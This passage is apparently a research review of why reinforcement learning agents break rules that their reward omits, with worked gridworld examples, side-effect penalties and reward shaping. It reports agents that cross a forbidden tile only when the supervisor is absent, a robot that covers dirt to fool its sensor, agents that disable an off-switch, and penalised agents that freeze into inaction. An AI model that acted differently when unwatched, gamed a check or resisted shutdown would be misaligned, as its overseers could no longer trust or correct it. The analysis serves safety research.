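Any $\beta$ above 2 causes at least one violation. With $\beta$ = 10, the first run through the marked cell returns 54, the 24th returns 46.04, and the 25th only ties with the straight route. An agent that always takes the best available route thus breaks the rule 24 times before the bonus becomes too small to favor the marked cell. The number of violations grows roughly as $\beta^2/4$, so doubling $\beta$ roughly quadruples it.

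If the agent has obeyed the rule by always avoiding a cell, its first visit there still earns the full $\beta$, however long training has lasted. On the original grid, the bonus can instead lead the agent to obey the rule. An agent that has gone straight through the centre many times has rarely visited the cells above and below it, so a large enough bonus draws it onto the detour for a while.

Counting visits works poorly in video games, where an agent may never see exactly the same state twice. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) instead trained a neural network to predict the output of a second, fixed network with random weights. The prediction is poor for unfamiliar screens, so its error can serve as the bonus. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game full of deadly obstacles, their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.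 The bonus also jumped at dangerous moments, such as when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy. The agent kept interacting with dangerous objects, a behavior Burda and colleagues call "dancing with skulls".

They made danger matter less to the agent by letting the intrinsic return continue past "game over", partly because an agent that expected no further reward after dying might become too cautious. When it dies, the agent then loses only the novelty it could have found in the time it spends replaying the early, familiar part of the game. This is sensible in a game, but where the forbidden event does real harm, it weakens one of the few pressures towards caution.

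The extra violations don't always lead to useful knowledge, either. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine whose alarm may or may not ring one day. At the start, the agent either inspects the machine and learns whether the alarm will ever ring, or switches on a display that shows random digits and colours. With a count-based bonus and a run of at least 64 steps, every optimal policy skips the inspection, because the display keeps producing more varied observations.

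Some intrinsic rewards don't draw an agent towards a forbidden place. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives language-model agents no novelty bonus and subtracts a fixed amount whenever an observation repeats an earlier one from the same episode. On the small grid, neither the straight route nor the shortest detour visits a cell twice, so this penalty does not change the gap between 46 and 44. However, it can teach an agent rules that the environment enforces. If every invalid action returns the same error message, then every invalid action after the first in an episode incurs the penalty, even if it is a different action. Breaking a penalty-free constraint produces no error message, so the agent can't learn the constraint this way.

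### Accidental entries during training

*A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) contrasts intrinsically motivated exploration with "blind" exploration, which uses no intrinsic signal to direct the agent. In a common blind method, the agent has a small probability $\varepsilon$ of taking a random action instead of the one it chose.

On the original grid with a penalty of 10 per entry, the best policy is the detour, and a well-trained agent that has stopped making random moves never enters the marked cell. During training, random moves sometimes take it there, because even the detour passes directly above or below the marked cell, where one of the four possible moves leads into it. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, a run that reaches the third column has at least a 2.5% chance of including an entry, even if the agent has already learned the detour perfectly. Out of 10,000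 such runs, at least 250 on average will include a violation, and testing only the finished agent would miss all of them.

A smaller $\varepsilon$ reduces the number of entries but slows learning. It cannot eliminate entries for an agent that learns only from its own experience, because such an agent learns about the penalty by receiving it.

### Reluctance to cause damage that nobody forbade

No designer can list everything a robot should leave alone. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) gives the example of an AI that kicks a credit card under a fridge while crossing a room, because nobody thought to penalise that. Researchers call such damage a *side effect*, and some have tried to make agents avoid side effects in general.

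Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced one of the best-known methods, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP). It penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue other goals. In the form used for larger environments, the reward becomes

$$r_{\text{AUP}}=r-\lambda\,\frac{|d_1|+\dots+|d_k|}{k}\qquad\text{with}\qquad d_i=Q_i^*(s,a)-Q_i^*(s,\varnothing)$$

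Here $r$ is the task reward, $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The designer supplies $k$ other reward functions, which can be random. $Q_i^*(s,a)$ is the return the agent could get from the $i$th of these if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued only that reward. The penalty grows with the average size of $d_i$, the difference in this return between taking action $a$ and doing nothing.

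The idea is that serious damage tends to affect many goals at once. Breaking a vase, for example, interferes with every goal that involves the vase. The penalty is light for actions the agent can easily undo. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) proves a bound on the difference in value between such states when auxiliary rewards are between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, two states that can each be reached from the other in one step differ in value by at most 1, while an irreversible change can make a difference of 100.

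AUP is thus a poor way to enforce an arbitrary rule, though it suits rules against breaking things. On the small grid, the agent can step back out of the marked cell in one move, so the mark adds nothing to the penalty for entering. The detour around it could even incur a larger total penalty, because it takes more moves.

The original tests used five tiny worlds, one adapted from the crate-pushing world in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. A standard learner pushed the crate irreversibly into a corner and bumped into a person. A planning agent with AUP achieved the best possible outcome in all five worlds. In the crate world, five random auxiliary goals were enough to do this.

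### The SafeLife experiments

Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, built a harder test. The levels are large grids whose cells live and die by the rules of Conway's Game of Life, so one careless step can set off a long chain of changes. The agent earns points for creating patterns in blue areas or removing red cells. Fragile green patterns often lie in between, but harming them does not affect the task reward. Wainwright and Eckersley deliberately left out an explicit penalty for this harm because it would make the test trivial. The agents they trained for reward performed well but caused large side effects.

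The side-effect score measures how much the green cells at the end of a run differ from how they would have been without the agent. A score of 0 means no disturbance, and disturbing one green pattern typically adds about 4.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli first let the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained a network to compress each observation into a single number, which they used as the only auxiliary reward. The agent learned the values of that reward for a million steps, then trained on the task while $\lambda$ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1. The comparison agent used PPO, a standard policy gradient algorithm, with only the task reward.

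| Task | AUP's reward compared with PPO's | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, easy static levels | higher | 27.8% |
| Create patterns, more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Create patterns, with randomly spawning cells | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | about equal | about 75% |

AUP reduced side effects on every task and earned less reward than PPO only on the levels with more green cells. In a separate set of runs on the easy static levels, the absolute side-effect score was 2.19 with AUP and 4.25 without, with rewards of 30.9 and 31.4. AUP therefore cut side effects by about half in these runs, much less than the table shows for the same task. The levels may explain part of the difference, since results varied noticeably between the randomly generated sets. The scores suggest that the PPO agent disturbed about one green pattern per run and the AUP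 agent about one every two runs, which is a useful reduction but means the agent still breaks the rule.

The agents in these comparisons were also trained and tested on the same levels, usually eight. When every run used a new level, the version of AUP that earned the most reward matched PPO's reward but reduced side effects by only about a fifth, from 5.04 to 3.95. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) addresses generalisation more directly by using SafeLife's side-effect signal to train a separate safety agent that is meant to transfer to new tasks.

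A cruder penalty, for any change from the starting state, led to fewer side effects than AUP in two of the static tasks, but agents earned less reward with it. On the levels with randomly spawning cells, where the world changes by itself, agents with this penalty wandered erratically and usually earned nothing.

### Where side-effect penalties fail

The weight $\lambda$ is hard to set. In the SafeLife runs, a final value of 0.5 instead of 0.1 lowered the side-effect score to 0.99 but also cut the reward from 30.9 to 12.1. At 5, the agent stopped moving, and both numbers were zero. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes similar sweeps with a simpler penalty. On the pattern-removal task, no middle value worked well, because side effects fell only after performance had collapsed. On the navigation task, agents did not reliably learn at any weight to walk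 through the robust yellow patterns and spare the fragile green ones. *RLVP* (2026) isolates the extreme case, training with a penalty and no reward for success. Every attempt ended in what the paper calls the "inaction trap", with zero success.

The penalty also depends on what counts as doing nothing. If it compares the current state with the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop changes that were already under way. If it compares the current state with a world in which the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. In one of the 2019 gridworlds, an agent penalized this second way saved a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, collected the reward, and then put the vase back so that it broke. AUP avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, but doing nothing can also be dangerous. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) gives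 the example of a self-driving car in a curve, which would crash if it did nothing.

A comparison that looks only one step ahead can miss delayed damage. In another of the 2019 worlds, the agent is shut down unless it disables an off-switch within two steps. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch at the first step incurs a penalty of only 1, because the agent could still disable it a step later, even though the difference between staying on and being off is 250. The agent left the switch alone under the full version of AUP, which looked nine steps ahead, but disabled it under a version that compared single steps.

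*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes that the futures AUP protects are the agent's own options. An agent would therefore incur no penalty for harming a person if the harm left its own abilities unchanged. Naiff and Goel describe another loophole, in which an agent penalised for gaining power can build a second agent to hold the power instead. AUP also gives no protection during training, because it shapes only the final policy. Turner presents AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact, not as a reliable way to stop AI systems from seeking power.

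Recent variants change what the penalty measures. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) penalises only losses in value, since the aim is to prevent harm. That choice calls for caution, because agents penalised only for losses in the 2019 experiments disabled the off-switch. Staying switched on increased their ability to pursue other goals, so it incurred no penalty. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary goals with scores from other evaluators, such as smaller AI models, and adjust the weight as harmful outcomes occur.

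*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) connects this research to agents that call software tools and may be unable to undo a careless call. In its experiments, adding examples of bad calls to the training data worked no better than fine-tuning on the good examples alone.

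## Experiments in which the reward left the rule out

Like SafeLife, several other test worlds deliberately leave a rule out of the reward. Researchers reward the agent for something else and count how often it breaks the rule. Some then add a penalty and train again. The agents mostly break the rule when breaking it earns more reward. The missing penalty is harder to establish as the cause, because several of the comparisons change other things along with the penalty. A language model may also break a rule because nobody told it the rule.

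### The gridworlds of 2017

In 2017, Leike and colleagues scored each run twice, once by the reward the agent receives and once by a performance function hidden from the agent. One of their grids tests for side effects. A box blocks the direct way to the goal, and the agent can push it but not pull it. The performance function subtracts a penalty from the reward that the agent never receives, which is 5 if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner, where the agent can't push it out again.

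Gallego later tested language models on this grid in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which gives the scores of the two main routes. The direct route pushes the box down into a corner and earns a visible return of 45 and a hidden score of 35. A detour two moves longer pushes the box sideways and earns 43 on both. Breaking the rule raises the visible return by 2, the same margin as on the example grid, and lowers the hidden score by 8.

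The absent-supervisor grid is the one where stepping on a certain tile brings a punishment only under supervision. The supervisor is present in half of the episodes, at random, and the punishment is 30. The performance function subtracts the 30 every time. In Gallego's version, the short route over the tile returns 47 without the penalty, and the way round returns 41. Three policies then have these averages:

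| Policy | Visible return | Hidden performance |
|---|---|---|
| Always cross the tile | 32 | 17 |
| Cross only when the supervisor is absent | 44 | 29 |
| Always go round | 41 | 41 |

Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms for a million steps each: A2C, which adjusts its policy directly, and Rainbow, which estimates the value of each action. Both earned high rewards but low performance scores on these grids. They took the short route when the supervisor was absent and pushed the box regardless of whether anyone could push it back. The supervisor result is the stronger evidence because the same agent encounters the same tile with and without a penalty in a single training run, and avoids it only when there is a penalty.

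Leike and colleagues dropped the worst quarter of their 20 runs to reduce noise, so the published curves average the remaining 15. If they ranked the runs by reward, the curves show agents that learned to earn high reward, and the dropped runs may have included agents that never found the shortcut.

In one gridworld, the agent has to pass a tile that has a 50% chance of freezing it for the rest of the episode. It can prevent this by making a detour to press a button. The designers wanted it to leave the button alone, but the reward favoured pressing it. A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow did not. When an interruption overrides Rainbow's chosen move, Rainbow attributes the result to the move that actually took place. Its estimate for the chosen move therefore stays as high as if interruptions never happened, so it doesn't learn that pressing the button would earn more reward.

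Another grid, a small island, comes close to giving the agent a stated rule, because the environment reports the agent's distance from the nearest water at every step. The designers want that distance to stay above zero even during training. Both algorithms learned to reach the goal, but each entered the water more than 100 times while learning. Neither can use a side constraint, so "it just gets ignored", in the paper's words. They eventually learned to avoid the water because entering it ends the episode and loses them the reward of 50 for reaching the goal.

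Leike and colleagues expected failures like these. An agent gains reward by overcoming a weakness that makes it miss the goal, but it gains none by correcting a reward function that omits a rule. More training therefore tends to help with such weaknesses but not with the missing rule.

### Language models on the same grids

Knowledge from a language model's earlier training might make up for a missing penalty. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the 2017 grids to text and tested four large models without further training. On the absent-supervisor grid, each unsupervised crossing produces a gap of 30 between the two scores. The supervisor is absent on about half the runs, so a model that always crosses when unsupervised has an average gap of about 15. The four models' gaps ranged from 13.5 to 17.1.

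"Specification gaming" seems the wrong name for this behavior, though Çağatan and Zhao use it. Their prompts left out the goal, the reward and the rule, and the models also took the short route under supervision. A model that saw the letter G on a map and headed straight for it would behave the same way, whatever the reward was.

Their training runs are better evidence. They trained smaller Qwen2.5 models on the visible reward with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, reached a visible reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25, although that run stopped before it had fully converged. The gap of 15 again implies that the model crossed the tile on practically every unsupervised run. But an agent that crossed on every run would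 lose 30 on the supervised half and average at most 35, so this model must have gone round the tile on many of the supervised runs. Training on the visible reward had begun to teach it to cross only when crossing carried no penalty.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the violations to poor exploration, saying that the model settles on the short route before it finds the safe one. That cannot be the whole explanation here, because a model that found the safe route would earn less by switching to it when the supervisor is away. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the result.

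Exploration explains more in the boat race, where the agent should sail laps round a small track. It earns 3 for entering an arrow tile in the right direction and loses 1 per move. A full lap takes eight moves and crosses four arrows, for a total of 4. Stepping back and forth over one arrow earns 1 every two moves, or 4 in eight, so the two policies tie, as the routes do when the example grid's goal is in the top right corner. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, with no extra training, sailed laps and got a visible reward of 24 and a hidden score of 48. The trained 7- and 14-billion-parameter models stepped back and forth and got a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. The visible rewards barely differ, so the policy an agent settles on depends largely on what it tries first.

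Stating the aim also changed behaviour, even though the reward stayed the same. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22.

### One-bit danger signals

Gallego tested whether a language model could discover a hidden rule from very little feedback. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash played five of the 2017 grids without any change to their weights. The prompts described the layout and the mechanics but not the safety rule, and initially told the model to navigate to the target efficiently. In each of three rounds, the model played three episodes, read a record of its runs, and rewrote its own instructions. The record marked each dangerous step with a one-bit warning that did not explain what was wrong.

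One comparison group kept the original instruction throughout. Another rewrote its instructions but received no warnings. The table gives the median visible and hidden scores over three repetitions.

| Grid and model | Fixed instruction | Rewriting, no warnings | Rewriting, with warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects, Claude | 44 / 38 | 45 / 35 | 43 / 43 |
| Side effects, Gemini | 45 / 35 | 45 / 35 | 43 / 43 |
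| Absent supervisor, Claude | 37 / 17 | 37 / 17 | 27 / 25 |
| Absent supervisor, Gemini | 27 / 17 | 41 / 41 | 41 / 41 |
| Boat race, Claude | 10 / 20 | −5 / −10 | 10 / 20 |
| Boat race, Gemini | 10 / 20 | 4 / 12 | 10 / 20 |

With warnings, both models learned to push the box sideways. Claude's instructions came to include the rule that entering the box's cell from the north was dangerous and from the west was safe. On the absent-supervisor grid, the paper's text reports a hidden score of 41 for both models, but its table lists a median of 25 for Claude, with a range from 17 to 41. On the off-switch grid, warnings led Claude to leave the button alone. Warnings were unnecessary on another grid, because an item that made the agent's later moves random also ruined its visible reward.

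Gallego concludes that prior knowledge alone was not enough, and the side-effects grid supports this. Both models' training data surely included plenty of text about boxes stuck in corners, yet without warnings they usually pushed the box into one. The results are more striking in an office version of the task, where the model handles ten support tickets per episode and earns a visible reward of 3 for closing a ticket but only 1 for resolving it. With a fixed instruction, both models closed all 50 tickets in five episodes and resolved none. With warnings, they resolved them all.

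The evidence is weaker for Gallego's further claim that thinking about reward alone makes agents less safe. The group without warnings read "No safety warnings" after every episode, even when it had just done something dangerous. This false reassurance could by itself teach a model that the shortcut was fine. In the boat race, Claude's visible reward fell from 10 to −5, so it was making a mistake rather than hacking the reward, as Gallego describes it. Gemini also usually learned to avoid the supervisor's tile without any warnings, perhaps because it generalised from the runs in which the tile reduced its reward by 30.

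The warnings were not a penalty either, since they did not change the visible reward. On the side-effects grid, the models gave up 2 points of reward to heed them because the prompt asked them to revise their instructions "to avoid dangerous actions while still reaching the target". Prior knowledge did not reveal the hidden rule, but once the models had worked it out from the warnings, their habit of following instructions led them to obey it without a penalty.

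### A robot that hides the dirt

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, studied agents trained from scratch. A robot on a five-by-five grid has 40 steps to deal with four dirty cells. It can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to a bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. A sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty. Covering dirt and vacuuming it each raise the reading by 1, but only deliveries to the bin count towards the true score, which the robot never receives.

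The baseline robot trained for 500 episodes with a reward based on changes in the sensor reading, plus a small shaping reward for moving towards the dirt or the bin. On its final test run it covered two units of dirt and delivered none. A second robot also lost 2 points of reward for each unit it covered, and 2 if it was still carrying dirt at the end. After 800 episodes it covered nothing and delivered two of the four units.

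Both robots finished with a sensor reading of 23 out of a possible 24, but a robot that never moved would score 20, because only the four dirty cells and the bin don't count at the start. The baseline was therefore further from gaming the sensor perfectly than its reading suggests. The best policy by the sensor's standard would be to cover everything.

Covering dirt yields only slightly more reward than delivering it to the bin. Across 20 random layouts, a hand-written program that covered all the dirt reached a reading of 24.0, and one that delivered it to the bin reached 23.9. Covering has an edge because it is quicker and the training discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.95 per step. It is also much easier to find by chance, since it takes one action, while a delivery requires going to the dirt, then to the bin, and taking the right action at each.

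For this reason, Osei gave the second robot 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning and drew half of each training batch from them. The baseline robot most likely had no demonstrations, since the paper describes them only as part of the remedy and says the baseline trained on the shaped sensor reward alone. This is not entirely clear, because a table of settings that is meant to cover both robots "except where noted" also lists the demonstrations. If the baseline had none, the robots differ in three ways: the penalty, the demonstrations and 300 extra episodes.

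An accident during development suggests that the demonstrations mattered a great deal. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote them in the robot's memory, and its deliveries then fell back towards the baseline's level even though the penalty still applied. The penalty can therefore explain why the robot stopped hiding dirt, but probably not the two deliveries.

Osei also proves an exact relation between the scores:

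$$\text{rise in the sensor reading} = \text{deliveries} + \text{cost}$$

The cost is the number of units covered, plus 1 if the robot ends the episode carrying dirt. Each unit the robot delivers adds 1 to the sensor reading and 1 to the deliveries. Each unit it covers, or picks up and never delivers, adds 1 to the reading and 1 to the cost. Dirt left on the floor adds nothing to any of the three. The cost therefore equals the reading minus the deliveries, so a designer can penalise this gap without measuring the true score. The proof assumes that the robot carries one unit at a time.

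For the second robot, the numbers are 3 = 2 + 1. The robot covered nothing, so the cost of 1 must come from a unit it picked up and never delivered. The fourth unit stayed on the floor. Osei nevertheless describes the final policy as free of both concealment and abandonment. By the paper's own measure, the penalty and the changes made with it reduced violations from two to one. The baseline's figures, 2 = 0 + 2, have a smaller flaw, because a rise of 2 from 20 gives 22, and Osei reports 23.

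The relation also guarantees that if the cost can never exceed $K$, the robot must deliver at least as many units as the rise in the reading minus $K$. This holds on every run, but it does not require the robot to clean, because a robot that stands still satisfies it with no rise and no deliveries.

### Rules that do not affect success

The experiments in *RLVP* use agents that do office and computer tasks. Bojie Li of Pine AI, a company that sells an AI assistant for phone calls and customer service, wrote the paper with Noah Shi of the University of Washington. Pine AI has a commercial interest in the problem because it can't use an agent that calls a customer at midnight, even if the call succeeds.

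The paper deals with rules it calls outcome-neutral, such as reading a file before changing it or not repeating a request that someone has just refused. Keeping such a rule does not determine whether the agent completes the task. Taken strictly, this means that keeping and breaking the rule earn the same reward. But the paper also argues that violations often raise apparent success, and if so, the reward favours breaking the rule.

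In the main test, the language model Qwen3-4B typed commands into a real computer terminal. A program checked each command for destructive actions, such as deleting a whole directory. Averaged over five training runs per condition, agents rewarded only for success committed 3.71 violations per episode, while agents trained with penalties committed 0.66. Task success was 12.2% without penalties and 9.7% with them, a difference well within the noise. The penalised agents took about three times as many productive actions, so they didn't comply by doing less. But success was so rare in both groups that the test gives little evidence of how much the rules would hinder an agent that is good at the task.

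The training method helps to explain the 3.71. Like GRPO, it judges each attempt against the others in its group. In simplified form, attempt $i$ out of $G$ has the advantage

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

and training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose four attempts all fail. Each has a reward of 0 and an advantage of 0, so the model learns nothing, even if one of the attempts wiped a disk. If that attempt also incurs a penalty of 1, its advantage becomes −0.75 and the others' becomes +0.25. The model then learns to avoid the destructive command from a group in which nobody succeeded.

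With success near 10%, many groups must have consisted entirely of failures, so the agents trained on success alone may have kept their initial destructive habits. Results on the paper's simpler tasks are consistent with this. The share of episodes without violations starts near zero and rises to about 100% with penalties, but never does so with the outcome reward alone. Violations arose differently on the absent-supervisor grid, where the agent learned from the reward when to cross.

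### Four design rules and the inaction trap

A penalty can also teach an agent to do nothing. *RLVP* proposes four rules to prevent this, and the first is to penalise only specific bad actions that a program can check. An agent penalised for unproductive steps could avoid the penalty by taking no steps. Designers should also keep the reward for success as the main reason to act, and never train on a penalty alone.

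The other two rules cover what the agent should do instead of violating a constraint. Designers should pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant action. They should also make sure that the agent tries this action early in training, adding a few scripted demonstrations if necessary, and that it cannot earn the credit by deceiving a judge. When the model judged its own compliance, agents averaged 0.94 violations per episode, against 0.38 with a fixed rule-checker. The self-judging model caught every violation, but it also raised false alarms about 6% of the time, which was enough to make the signal unreliable.

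The example grid shows why a penalty fails by itself. If we remove the reward of 50 for reaching the goal and the penalty for moving, and keep only the penalty of 10 for entering the marked cell, every policy that stays out of the cell returns 0. Walking round to the goal is then no better than pushing against the outer wall forever, and an agent that sometimes moves at random does best to keep well away from the centre.

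In the penalty-only runs in *RLVP*, a 30-billion-parameter model doing theorem proving lost points for every proof step that produced an error. All of these runs ended in inaction, because a model that attempts nothing makes no errors. When the model also earned credit for progress, one run of three succeeded completely and the other two still collapsed. On airline customer-service tasks, generic rules such as confirming before each tool call also led to inaction within a few rounds of training, because the safest way to obey them was never to use the risky tools.

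Keeping a reward for success doesn't always prevent the trap. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a newcomer into a simulated community with an arbitrary unwritten norm, such as which door to use in a café. They trained a separate agent for each of 50 norms with a deep Q-network, a standard method that estimates the value of each action. The agent gained 10 for reaching each of two goals and lost 0.1 per step.

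Without penalties, the agents with the simpler network reached both goals on all 150 test runs in the familiar café, but broke the norm on 140 of them. Li and colleagues then added penalties of 20 per violation and 5 per collision. The number of runs that reached both goals without a violation rose only from 10 to 12, while average task success fell from 100% to 10.7%. The penalised agents waited on 55% of their steps, and in about a fifth of the runs they did nothing but wait.

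Success seems to depend on the type of norm. The penalised agents succeeded without a violation on a third of the runs when the norm concerned only which cells an agent may enter, as on the example grid, but on none when it concerned the timing of moves or the shape of a queue. An agent that cannot work out which of its moves caused a penalty may find no better policy than waiting.

### Separating the possible causes

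An agent may break a rule because breaking it earns more reward, because the reward is the same either way and an old habit persists, because nobody told it the rule, or because it never discovers the compliant action. Researchers can distinguish these causes only through the design of the experiment, since a violation count looks the same in all four cases.

An experiment best isolates the effect of the reward when it changes nothing else. The absent-supervisor grid comes closest to this, and A2C, Rainbow and probably the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model all responded to the difference. Li and colleagues also kept the network, observations and training seeds the same, but they removed the collision penalty along with the penalty for violations. To isolate the penalty, Osei's comparison would need four robots, one for each combination of having or lacking the penalty and the demonstrations,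 all trained for 800 episodes. *RLVP* has a similar problem because its full method adds credits and demonstrations to the penalty. In its tests, the penalty without those additions did not reliably produce agents that were both compliant and successful.

Another task in *RLVP* shows that an agent can fail to follow a rule even when breaking it earns no reward. To change a protected file, the agent must first read an access list and request permission. If it skips either step, the computer reports success but changes nothing, so the agent can only succeed by following the rule. The untrained model never read the list, even with the rule in its prompt, and no reward-based method taught it to, because it never made a correct attempt that could be reinforced. A single demonstration solved the problem.

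It is easier to test whether an agent breaks a rule out of ignorance. When Li and colleagues told the language model GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, it completed its task without a violation in 90.7% of runs, compared with 44.0% when it had to infer the rule from what it saw. The prompts also mentioned the 20-point penalty, so this result does not show how the model would treat a rule that carries no penalty.

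The violation rates also depend on the maps. Li and colleagues built every test episode so that the shortest route breaks the norm, and the 2017 side-effects grid puts the box in the way for the same reason. Rates near 100% therefore apply to situations where following the rule means taking a longer route to the reward, and they don't measure how often agents would break rules outside such tests.

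In the most useful experiment for language models, researchers would state a rule plainly, leave it out of the reward, and train the model for a long time on tasks where breaking the rule earns more reward. They would count violations before and after training. An increase would mean that training on reward had made the model less likely to follow the rule. If violations were common at the start and stayed common, that would suggest a cause that predates the training.

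## Penalties and reward shaping: what form and size change behaviour

A designer can make a stated rule affect an agent's behaviour by adding a term to the reward. Some terms cancel out over the episode, so they never change which policy is optimal, however large they are. Others change the optimal policy only if they are large enough.

### Two meanings of "reward shaping"

In the broad sense, "reward shaping" is any term added to the reward to steer the agent. Kushwaha and Biron use it this way when they rank reward shaping below other ways of keeping an agent safe. A penalty for entering the marked cell is shaping in this sense, and it is meant to make a different policy optimal.

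In the narrow sense, the added term is only a training aid. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes an agent that trains on the task reward plus an extra term, while its designer still judges it by the task reward alone. The extra term should help the agent find a good policy sooner without changing which policies are good. The claim that "shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged" can therefore be true of a training aid but not of a penalty. Osei's cleaning robot had both a small movement bonus as a training aid and a penalty for hiding dirt.

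A poorly designed shaping reward can change the task. Bahrpeyma describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm gave an agent extra reward for riding a bicycle towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles and collect the reward repeatedly. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, deliberately reproduced this flaw on small navigation grids. Their bonus rewarded the agent for moving closer to the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, so moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells yielded about as much reward as reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned the task.

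The same thing can happen with a bonus for obeying a rule. Suppose a designer gives the agent a reward of 3 for leaving the marked cell and no penalty for entering it. Each time the agent steps out and back in, it gains 3 and loses 2 for the moves, so it does best to repeat this forever.

### Why a potential cannot make a rule bind

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that makes such loops worthless. The designer chooses a *potential* $\Phi$, which assigns a number to every state. For a move from state $s$ to state $s'$, the agent then receives

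$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

in addition to the task reward. This is *potential-based shaping*. Ng and colleagues proved that it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer chooses.

The proof adds up the discounted extra reward over a run of $n$ moves that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_n$:

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big]+\gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big]+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}\big[\gamma\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_{n-1})\big]=\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$$

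Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these cancel. The designer removes the last one by setting the potential to zero in every state that ends an episode. In a task that never ends, discounting shrinks the last term to zero, as long as the potential is bounded. The remaining term, $-\Phi(s_0)$, depends only on where the agent starts, so the returns of all policies shift by the same amount and their ranking does not change.

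Now suppose a designer tries to enforce the rule on the example grid with a potential of −10 on the marked cell and 0 everywhere else. The straight route then earns:

| Move | Task reward | Potential term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into the second cell | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Into the marked cell | −1 | −10 | −11 |
| Out of the marked cell | −1 | +10 | +9 |
| Into the goal | +49 | 0 | +49 |
| Whole route | 46 | 0 | 46 |

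The agent loses 10 when it enters and gets 10 back when it leaves. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, similarly explain that each transition subtracts the potential the last one added. The detour still returns 44, which is less than 46, and even a potential of minus one million would not change that.

The agent recovers the penalty only by leaving the marked cell. If entering the cell ended the episode, a potential of −10 there would therefore work as an ordinary penalty. The theorem excludes this case by requiring a potential of zero in states that end an episode.

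A rule binds only if it changes which policy is best, so reward shaping that preserves the optimal policies cannot make a rule bind. If breaking the rule was optimal before the designer added the shaping, it is still optimal afterwards. This also applies to newer schemes that do not use the usual potential function, such as the one Bahrpeyma describes, which gives the agent a bonus for exploring and takes all of it back before the episode ends.

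Ng and colleagues also showed that any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or multiplication by a positive constant can alter the optimal policy in some problem. Such a change may still leave the optimal policy the same in a particular problem. For example, a flat penalty of 1 for entering the marked cell is not potential-based, but the straight route is still the best choice.

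### What a potential does during training

A potential can still affect what an agent does while it learns. Bahrpeyma explains that Wiewiora proved in 2003, for Q-learning with a table of values and the usual ways of choosing actions, that adding potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting the agent's value estimates at $\Phi$ instead of zero. A potential of −10 on the marked cell therefore works like a low initial estimate of that cell. The agent may avoid the cell for a while, but once random moves have taken it through often enough, it learns that the short route is better.

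A potential can also lead an agent into more danger. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained agents on 9×9 grids in which a line of lava with a single gap separates the start from the goal. Stepping into the lava ends the episode with no task reward. One potential rose as the straight-line distance to the goal fell. Another did the same but was also lower on cells next to the lava, as a warning. The table shows how often episodes ended in the lava during the first 500,000 training steps, averaged over ten runs, for agents that could see a 7×7 area around them.

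| Extra reward | Episodes that ended in lava |
|---|---|
| None | 22.5% |
| Potential based on straight-line distance | 53.3% |
| The same, lowered next to lava | 56.3% |
| Potential based on the shortest open path | 28.9% |

The increase occurs because the potential must be 0 at the end of an episode, whether the agent ends in the lava or at the goal. The distance potential rises from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, so halfway along, a step into the lava earns about 0.5 in extra reward, while the best step towards the goal earns only about 0.12. Lowering the potential beside the lava by another 0.118 doesn't help, because the agent gets that amount back whether it steps away from the lava or into it.

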